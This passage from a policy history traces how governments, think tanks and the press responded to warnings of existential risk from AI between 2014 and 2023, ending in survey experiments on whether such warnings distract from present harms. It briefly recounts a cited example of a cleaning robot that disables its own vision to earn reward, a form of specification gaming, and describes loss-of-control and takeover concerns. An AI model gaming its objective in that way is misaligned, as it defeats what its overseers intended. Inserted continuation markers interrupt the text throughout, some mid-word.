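Russell had already answered the general point in 2014 with the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that they are wrong in a given case, and other forecasters have promised too much too soon. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gave a better reply to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, but companies were spending heavily to build general AI, so Russell compared the situation to sending people to Mars with no plan for what they would breathe.

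Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100, published its first report in September 2016. Its 17 panelists considered life in a typical North American city in 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They wrote that no machine had long-term goals of its own and that none was likely to in the near future. The panel had looked only fourteen years ahead and addressed only imminent threats, but reporters could easily read its finding as a verdict on the whole argument. AI100 took a different tone in its 2021 follow-up, writing that machine-learning methods were still far from fully general AI but that the field had made important progress towards more general systems.

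One of the panelists, Oren Etzioni, also polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, on when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. MIT Technology Review published the results and announced in the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence but not whether they thought it was dangerous.

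The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, objected to how the warnings were presented. Each year it held a public vote for a "Luddite Award", named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In January 2016 the winners were "alarmists" about AI, chiefly Musk and Hawking. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said he did not think either man was a Luddite, but that they encouraged a wider hostility to technology by demonising AI. The foundation had heard the opposing case at a debate it held in June 2015, where Russell and Soares both spoke.

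The label misdescribed what the campaigners wanted. The Future of Life Institute's slogan was that the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". The Niskanen Center, another think tank, quoted that line with approval in a submission to the White House, even though it argued there that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and school debating clubs. Atkinson's complaint about the effects of alarming language was reasonable, but nobody on either side had tested it.

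The submissions that MIRI collected are a small sample chosen by an interested party, but they show how critics combined the two objections. Sven Koenig wrote for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery that the media featured "celebrity non-experts" and that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. He also feared that exaggerated hopes would lead to disappointment and a backlash against AI research. That concern was partly about money, and the critics had interests to protect, as did the institutes that relied on donations. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, links much of the hostility among researchers in the older, logic-based tradition of AI to memories of "AI winters", when funders lost patience with the field.

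In his submission for the AAAI, Stephen Smith wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and he warned against letting false perceptions of threat curtail research. He also called for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep oversight. On this point Smith asked for more state intervention than Soares, who feared extinction but recommended against broad regulation.

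Musk kept asking for regulation, and in July 2017 he told the National Governors Association that AI was an existential risk and that regulators should act before a disaster. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a businessman ask for rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that a regulator's first job would be to find out. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard complained that the argument for existential risk from AI was "rarely spelled out in detail" and summarised it through Kurzweil's singularity. This was a fair criticism of Musk's speeches but not of Bostrom, who had spelled the argument out over some 300 pages without depending on Kurzweil's dates.

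### The White House, October 2016

The Obama administration co-hosted five workshops in 2016, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written comments. The National Science and Technology Council then published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 12 October. The report's best-known judgement is that fears of superintelligence, which the council considered distant, "should have little impact on current policy".

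One reason was that the council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it very unlikely within 20 years. A footnote recorded a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries ahead. To show how hard AI is to predict, another footnote cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin toss. That finding casts just as much doubt on a confident forecast that general AI was decades away.

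The council's other reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and pay for research on longer-term ones. An official could accept this without taking a view on superintelligence. The argument holds as long as research is the best preparation, which most of the institutes giving the warnings believed in 2016. It fails if the danger requires something a government would not otherwise do, such as blocking a system's release, or if there is too little time for research to finish.

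The council also framed the issue, in Entman's sense, through its wording. It called loss of control "a dystopian vision", noted its long history in science fiction, and attributed the recent attention to "some influential industry leaders". It contrasted this with a "more positive view" held by "many researchers", who expected machines to be helpers and teammates. A reader would conclude that AI frightened businessmen but not scientists. But the two views are compatible, and Russell held both.

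Twenty-five pages later, the council's tone changed. It quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper published that June, whose first author had spoken at one of the workshops. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for finding no mess, or knock over a vase if that lets it clean faster. Bostrom had written about the same fault on a larger scale, in which a machine satisfies only the letter of its instructions. The council neither called the problem speculative nor mentioned any connection with the superintelligence it had set aside. It described the problem as one of giving machines common sense, and recommended that AI and safety professionals build up a mature field of "AI safety engineering".

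This contrast is good evidence that presentation mattered, because the same officials were judging related ideas in the same document. But the two passages also differ in substance. A robot that breaks vases is likely to appear soon and do little damage, while a superintelligence that escapes control is a distant and catastrophic risk. The council therefore had a reason to treat them differently, however they were described.

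Officials also wanted early warning, so the council asked one of its subcommittees to watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders. Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for, such as a household robot that could do all the usual cleaning tasks as well as a person, or a system that could use what it had learned from English and Spanish to translate Chinese into French. The surveys the council considered useful included one co-written by Bostrom, in which half the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

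A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), appeared a day later. Its opening letter mentions science fiction only to say that AI has moved beyond it. A short passage on long-term safety describes Good's intelligence explosion without using that name. It says that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement" and calls for research on confining such systems and keeping them aligned with their designers' goals.

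Obama gave his own view in a WIRED interview published on the same day as the main report. According to MIRI, he said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. He thought that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would work out what to do, a plan that depends on general AI arriving slowly and someone in government continuing to watch for it.

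Press outlets emphasised different parts of what Obama and his White House said about AI. MIT News, whose university employed the other interviewee, summarised Obama's interview as a conversation about cybersecurity, self-driving cars and diversity in technology, with some discussion of Star Trek. In Inverse, Jack Crosbie began with the idea of machines deciding that people don't matter. He found it both reassuring and a little worrying that the president had considered a "Skynet-like robot takeover", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) described the White House's wish not to regulate AI broadly as the most important news for researchers.

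MIRI called the outcome "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable, although the council had just advised the government to give MIRI's main concern little influence. This response makes sense because MIRI had asked for research without regulation, and on paper it got that.

The United States had clearly reached the first of the four levels of official credibility. Putting it on the second would be generous, because the council granted that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence but did not accept it as a risk that should drive policy. The research plan moved towards the third level by listing topics, but did not reach it because it assigned them no money, while the federal government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. Donald Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks after the report came out,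 so the people who had promised to watch for milestones soon left office.

Congress continued to discuss the subject, but more hopefully. In 2018 the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing on narrow and general AI, with witnesses including Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The organisers wanted to explore the "game-changing potential and implications" of general AI, and did not treat it as science fiction or mainly as a danger.

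### Westminster and Brussels

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its own report on the same day as the White House. Groups that worried about extinction had submitted evidence to the committee without difficulty. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists a joint written submission from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge risk centre, the Future of Life Institute and a fourth group, alongside one from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

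The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in 2016. *Back to the future* (2016), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, stresses the report's points on privacy, consent, accountability and liability, and its proposal for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology. Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, said AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars* and that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but that careful scrutiny should begin at once. She added that science fiction was slowly becoming science fact, so reporters were not the only ones using science fiction to discuss AI. Business Insider reported her measured remarks under a much more alarming headline, *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

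The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. It did not create the commission, but later that year it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which dealt mainly with data and with AI systems already in use. Charity funded work on longer-range questions. Hawking spoke at the opening of a new Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, which the Leverhulme Trust funded with £10 million. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* says the centre's researchers would work closely with policymakers.

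A House of Lords committee on AI reported in April 2018, concentrating on data monopolies, health, jobs and education. It said that AI in popular culture was very far from the more mundane reality, and relayed researchers' complaints that Hollywood and sensational reporting had given the public too negative a view. One of the five principles it proposed for an AI code was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This principle covers weapons and fraud as well as the dangers Bostrom feared, so a peer could support it without believing in superintelligence. Britain was still at the first level in 2018, as it had been in 2016.

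The European Parliament came closest to adopting the language of extinction. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a report on civil law and robots. It said AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that if people were unprepared this could threaten their control over their own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. The non-binding resolution that the Parliament passed in February 2017 kept the possibility that AI might surpass human intellect, but changed "a few decades" to "the long-term" and dropped the warning about control and survival. It also kept the draft's opening, which invoked Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a clay servant of Jewish legend. The resolution puts the Parliament at the first level, although the draft was closer to the second.

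### Did famous names move governments?

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, offered the most direct account of how the warnings affected policy. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) puts public statements about AI from 2014 to 2018 in chronological order and traces them into government documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they had authority in one field and used it in another. The paper concludes that their statements influenced policy documents while AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and it recommends bringing those experts into policymaking. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, adds that 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking's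 name.

The White House report states that industry leaders had drawn attention to fears about AI, and the president was also asked about Bostrom's book. But the council that wrote the report mentioned the warnings in order to set them aside. If Musk and Hawking had an effect here, they influenced what officials felt obliged to discuss much more than what they decided.

The claim that experts were absent is less convincing for government than for the press. The White House heard from the AAAI, the Association for Computing Machinery, Google and OpenAI, and the Commons committee questioned Stephen Muggleton, a professor of machine learning, in its first session. Newspapers did rely on other sources. The Reuters Institute at Oxford studied 760 British articles from 2018 and found that nearly 60% were about industry products or announcements, and that 12% mentioned Musk. The label "expanding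 expert" also doesn't fit Russell, who knew as much about AI as any of the critics and signed the same article as Hawking.

A chronology also cannot show what officials would have written if the celebrities had kept quiet. AI was improving quickly in those years. According to the White House report, the best error rate on a well-known image-recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and Mathias mentioned Go in her statement. Governments would very probably have written reports about AI anyway. The paragraph on superintelligence is the part most likely to have been included because of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, and in the American report it fills about half a page.

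Galanos's thesis raises the possibility that frightening statements helped to sell AI. The idea draws on marketing research, which found that bad publicity can raise sales of little-known products by making people aware of them. Investors put a lot of money into AI in the years when Musk was calling it a demon, but companies had many other reasons to buy it. The finding about little-known products also may not apply to AI, which was already getting wide press coverage.

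## Why did governments begin to discuss extinction in 2023?

By 2021, existential risk from AI had a small place in British policy. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, the columnist Andrew Orlowski (2023) found three paragraphs on it at the end of the 62-page National AI Strategy of 2021. He read them as a sensible dismissal, although ministers said in the strategy that they took seriously the long-term risk from AGI with the wrong goals. In 2023, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission both used the word "extinction" in major speeches.

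In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023.

### The letter, the article and the laughter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but newspapers first reported it a week later. By then it had more than 1,100 signatures, and Fortune (2023) led with those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They gave their reasons as a series of questions, starting with propaganda and lost jobs and ending with "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the "loss of control of our civilization".

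The footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the faults of existing language models. To show that AI was becoming competitive with humans, the institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and an early study of the model's abilities. This evidence had no direct bearing on whether AI would escape control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and did not sign it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published on TIME magazine's website on 29 March, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs and wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. He knew how this would sound, but argued that politicians would agree to so large a demand only if they believed their own children would otherwise die.

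Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both texts at the White House press briefing on 30 March. He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, answered seriously, citing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and a "comprehensive process" across the government. Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript records laughter several times in the next minute. Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said the government was taking AI very seriously, thanked him "for the drama" and took another question.

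Jean-Pierre had just given a straight answer about a letter that warned of losing control of civilisation, so the laughter at Doocy's question is weak evidence that the philosophical case could not be taken seriously in a press room. The letter's thousand signatories wanted a six-month pause, whereas Yudkowsky, writing alone, wanted a shutdown backed by force. Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre remarked on, also contributed to the laughter. He had simplified the claim too, since Yudkowsky expected everyone to die if somebody built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, which is narrower than expecting it from AI development in general.

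Doocy's last question was whether President Biden worried that AI could become "self-aware". The case for AI risk does not depend on AI becoming self-aware. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), a report in The Independent, then conflated the letter with Yudkowsky's text, so that the letter appeared to come from his institute.

### A resignation and a hearing

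On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about AI. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, when few researchers believed in them, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He had not signed the pause letter. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He later said that Google had acted responsibly and that he had left so he could speak without considering the effect on the company.

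A U.S. Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 16 May 2023. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), subcommittee chairman Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software in a copy of his voice. He said such advances were "no longer fantasies of science fiction".

Senator Blumenthal read Altman his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which he said was his own biggest nightmare. Altman responded by discussing jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. When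 pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but he did not repeat his earlier statement about humanity's existence.

Most of the other senators asked about concrete problems. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling station in Minnesota, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn had asked it for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would pay him. Senator John Kennedy did ask the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, but he did not explore how that might happen and instead asked for ideas about regulation.

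### Twenty-two words

On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a statement that did mention extinction, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The centre, a San Francisco non-profit, said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted signatories to see how many others shared their view. Altman's evasive testimony suggests that people did find this difficult.

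The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said his group chose the word "extinction" because "existential risk" could mean many things to many people, and it wanted to make clear that it was not talking about a damaged economy (Heaven, 2023, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*). The statement leaves out almost everything else that people might disagree about, including any date, probability, policy or account of how AI would kill anyone. This meant that people who wanted a moratorium could sign it alongside people who were about to train the next model.

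The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities, a US congressman and a former president of Estonia also signed. The centre's list of notable signatories did not include Musk, whose name had led the coverage in March.

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk of extinction as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the statement made. The signatories had agreed only that extinction from AI and nuclear war belonged on the same list of priorities. These claims differ because a government can give equal priority to two dangers of very different likelihood, but newspapers were still using the stronger one in October.

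The press release also stated that "leaders from Meta have not signed". LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous", so the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award were split two to one. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious" and that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than in 1950.

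Whittaker had a point about machines' goals, because the statement and the pause letter cited no observed case of an AI pursuing power over people. But she was wrong about machines' ability, which had grown since 1950, when no computer could hold a conversation. By 2023 one could draft a senator's speech, which made it more plausible that machines would one day match people at most intellectual work. She and others also made a separate objection, that talk of extinction distracted from harm already under way.

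### From the statement to Bletchley

British officials had started using similar language slightly earlier. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole statement to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). Six years earlier, the same parliament had cut a warning about human survival from its resolution on robots. Von der Leyen attributed the statement to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed an international panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate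 change, but announced nothing aimed specifically at preventing extinction. The rest of the passage concerned finishing the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and giving start-ups access to European supercomputers.

Sunak quoted the statement in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) opens with his optimism about technology. In the passage that made the news, transcribed in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he discussed biological weapons, terrorism and fraud, then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of a "super intelligence". He immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this and that he did not want to be alarmist.

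Sunak's caveats were often lost in press coverage. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed the comparison to him. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, The Spectator's Heale (2023) thought "Dr Doom" a fitting nickname for him. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported his remark that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, along with the views of experts who thought he still gave too much attention to speculative catastrophes.

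The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. In it they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but did not mention extinction.

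On the second day of the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models before and after release. It was to cover risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had committed £100 million in April, a month before the extinction statement. The taskforce's main purpose at first was to build British capability in large AI models. With the institute, Britain had reached the third level of official credibility, which is staff and money. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit.

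The texts differ in what they asked for as much as in how they described the danger.

| Text | Words for the danger | Comparison | Action sought or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues, May 2014 | superintelligence, "singularity" | a message from aliens | more research |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | "nonhuman minds", "loss of control" | cloning and other technologies that society has paused | six-month halt, then regulation |
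| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | "extinction" | pandemics, nuclear war | a global priority |
| von der Leyen, September 2023 | "extinction", in quotation | the same, plus the climate panel | the AI Act, an expert panel |
| Sunak, October 2023 | "extinction", in quotation; "super intelligence" | pandemics, nuclear war | a testing institute |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "catastrophic" harm, "issues of control" | none | shared research, more summits |

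"Singularity" is the clearest example of a term that was dropped. In 2014, Hawking, Russell and their co-authors had credited the word to Vinge, but none of the 2023 texts in the table contains it. "Nonhuman minds" appeared in the pause letter but not in the later texts. "Extinction" lasted longer, but von der Leyen and Sunak both used it while quoting someone else, which let them pass on the warning without endorsing it. When dozens of governments had to agree on a text of their own, they left the word out.

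The terms "control" and "alignment" lasted. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British press coverage published that June, admitted to having known the word only in connection with car tyres. Five months later, the word appeared in a declaration signed by China and the United States.

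### The same argument as in 2014

In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors had imagined machines "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) treats that passage and the 2023 letters as part of one continuous concern, and the pause letter's "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete" has a similar rhythm. Two of Hawking's co-authors were also involved in the 2023 letters. Max Tegmark led the institute that published the pause letter, and Russell signed the extinction statement.

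If anything, the public case had become less detailed. The 2014 article had outlined the intelligence explosion. The pause letter gave its reasoning only in footnotes, and the extinction statement gave none. A reader who wanted to know why a machine might turn against people still had to read Bostrom, Russell or the newer papers that the Future of Life Institute cited.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, collected in September 2024. It found many bold claims with little support, and several papers in which machines escape control by becoming conscious. The review covered only two journal databases, however, and much technical work on AI first appears as unreviewed preprints. Politicians were therefore already paying attention to the risk while the academic literature still offered little evidence for it, though better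 evidence may have existed elsewhere.

By 2023, officials could no longer treat it as the consensus that general AI was a long way off. In 2016, the White House's first reason for setting superintelligence aside was that general AI was at least decades away. Hinton had believed much the same until 2022, but changed his mind after watching the systems Google and OpenAI were building. Experts still disagreed, and at the Senate hearing Marcus guessed that AGI might be 50 years off.

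### Why 2023?

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, gave the simplest explanation. He told the hearing that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. Blumenthal's cloned voice, Blackburn's song and Klobuchar's false address all support his explanation. Officials had used the product, or had watched their staff use it, and could see that AI mattered without hearing a philosophical argument.

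Using ChatGPT helps explain why politicians wanted to talk about AI in the spring of 2023, but it explains much less about why some of them talked about extinction. After using it, senators mostly worried about elections, copyright and jobs. Blumenthal even read a sentence about human extinction as one about employment. ChatGPT had also been available for four months when reporters in the White House press room laughed at a question about extinction.

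Newspapers had also covered the subject before. Nerlich found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned AI and existential risk, with a marked rise from about 2017. The total is a rough measure, because such a search also picks up articles about AI as an existential risk to a firm or a profession. Even so, the rise clearly began before ChatGPT was released.

The change in tone fits better with who was delivering the message. Three days before her speech to the Parliament, von der Leyen told the G20 that it was "telling that even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023). Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the Senate hearing historic because he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before. Blumenthal's witnesses at another hearing in July were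 Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal cited experts' warnings about engineered diseases and interference with nuclear weapons as well as lost jobs (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

Sunak and von der Leyen both introduced the extinction statement by describing who had signed it. The one-sentence statement contains no evidence, so listeners could judge it only by its signatories. This made the warning easy to accept, but anyone could counter it by naming an equally eminent sceptic, such as LeCun.

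The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gave officials policies to consider. The nuclear comparison, for example, suggested inspectors and treaties. Senators and witnesses had begun reasoning this way two weeks before the statement came out. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, Lindsey Graham proposed licences like those for nuclear power plants, and Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency.

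People had compared AI to other catastrophic risks long before 2023. Nerlich recalls that when the Cambridge risk centre put AI beside nuclear war and rogue biotechnology in 2012, some tabloids nicknamed it the centre for Terminator studies. In 2014, Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. COVID-19 probably made the comparison more persuasive. Hendrycks argued in the press release that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and by 2023 every minister in Europe had lived through one. But the comparison could also lead people to a milder conclusion than intended. In June 2023 Martin Rees, the astronomer who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, wrote that AI posed a pandemic-scale threat but would not bring about the death of humanity.

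Orlowski argued instead that ministers had fallen for "a giant work of collaborative science fiction" funded by rich believers. He pointed to Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak and chaired a government research agency. The Times reported Clifford's warning on its front page as "two years to save the world". Nerlich notes that other newspapers reported it differently, saying that within two years AI could be powerful enough to kill many people. Orlowski also cited an estimate that effective altruists had spent about $500 million on the cause. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names the main donors as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried.

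Rees had already helped to write a House of Lords report on extreme risks, and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate a memorandum the day before Altman testified. But the record of that hearing shows that groups with other concerns also had access. The institute's memorandum takes up about three pages, while a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with rights and democratic values, fills more than 1,200.

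Contacts also explain where governments began to discuss extinction better than they explain when. Britain, home to DeepMind and to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, went furthest in 2023, though Sunak also had ordinary political reasons for wanting to host a world summit. The same advocates had been lobbying and giving evidence since at least 2016 without comparable results, and one of the three donors, Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in the month ChatGPT came out. Orlowski's evidence that ministers had suspended their judgement is thin. It includes an MP's speculation about a computer that kills every cow on the planet, and an anonymous insider's claim that doubters could forget a career in Whitehall. Yet Sunak had told the public not to lose sleep, and his new institute's first job was to test existing products.

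These explanations are hard to separate because the product made some of the messengers important. Hassabis and Legg, who both signed the extinction statement, had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2010, when few officials would have known their names. Framing also had some effect. The statement was a single sentence with no timetable or demands, so a leader could quote all of it in a speech, which wasn't possible with Yudkowsky's article. But before the centre published the statement, the British taskforce already had its funding and Downing Street was already using the word "existential".

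The sentence that Blumenthal read to Altman is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because its wording stayed the same while Altman's position changed. Altman published it on his blog in February 2015, when he ran a programme for start-ups and OpenAI did not yet exist. Eight years later, Blumenthal read it to him under oath because Altman now ran the company behind ChatGPT, but even then Blumenthal thought it was about jobs.

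## Did talk of extinction distract from present harms or serve the industry?

Critics of the 2023 warnings argued that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing, helped large companies shape regulation, and came from a narrow ideology. Many combined these arguments. Computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the warnings a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies (cited in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

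The charges need separate answers. A company could profit from a warning that did nothing to reduce concern about biased software, and people with strange beliefs about the far future could still be right about AI. Even if every charge were true, AI could still be dangerous. The charges affect credibility because an official who accepts one of them has a reason to dismiss the argument without hearing it.

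### Did it distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As an argument, the charge goes roughly like this:

1. Governments, funders and the public have limited attention and money for AI's problems.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a substantial share of both.
3. Without that talk, much of this share would have gone to present harms, such as biased software, misinformation and loss of privacy.
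4. So present harms get less than they otherwise would.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because it concerns what would have happened without the warnings. The word "distract" also implies that attention to extinction is misplaced, and whether it is depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Bristow and colleagues think disagreement about that likelihood drives much of the quarrel. People who work on present harms mostly consider the prospect of uncontrollable AI negligible for the foreseeable future. People who fear it reply that dealing only with present harms may be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

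*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That principle justifies giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't show how much.

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The experiments had 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance.

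One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and severity, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions.

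The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of tests. Researchers usually treat a finding with a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
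| The same, 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
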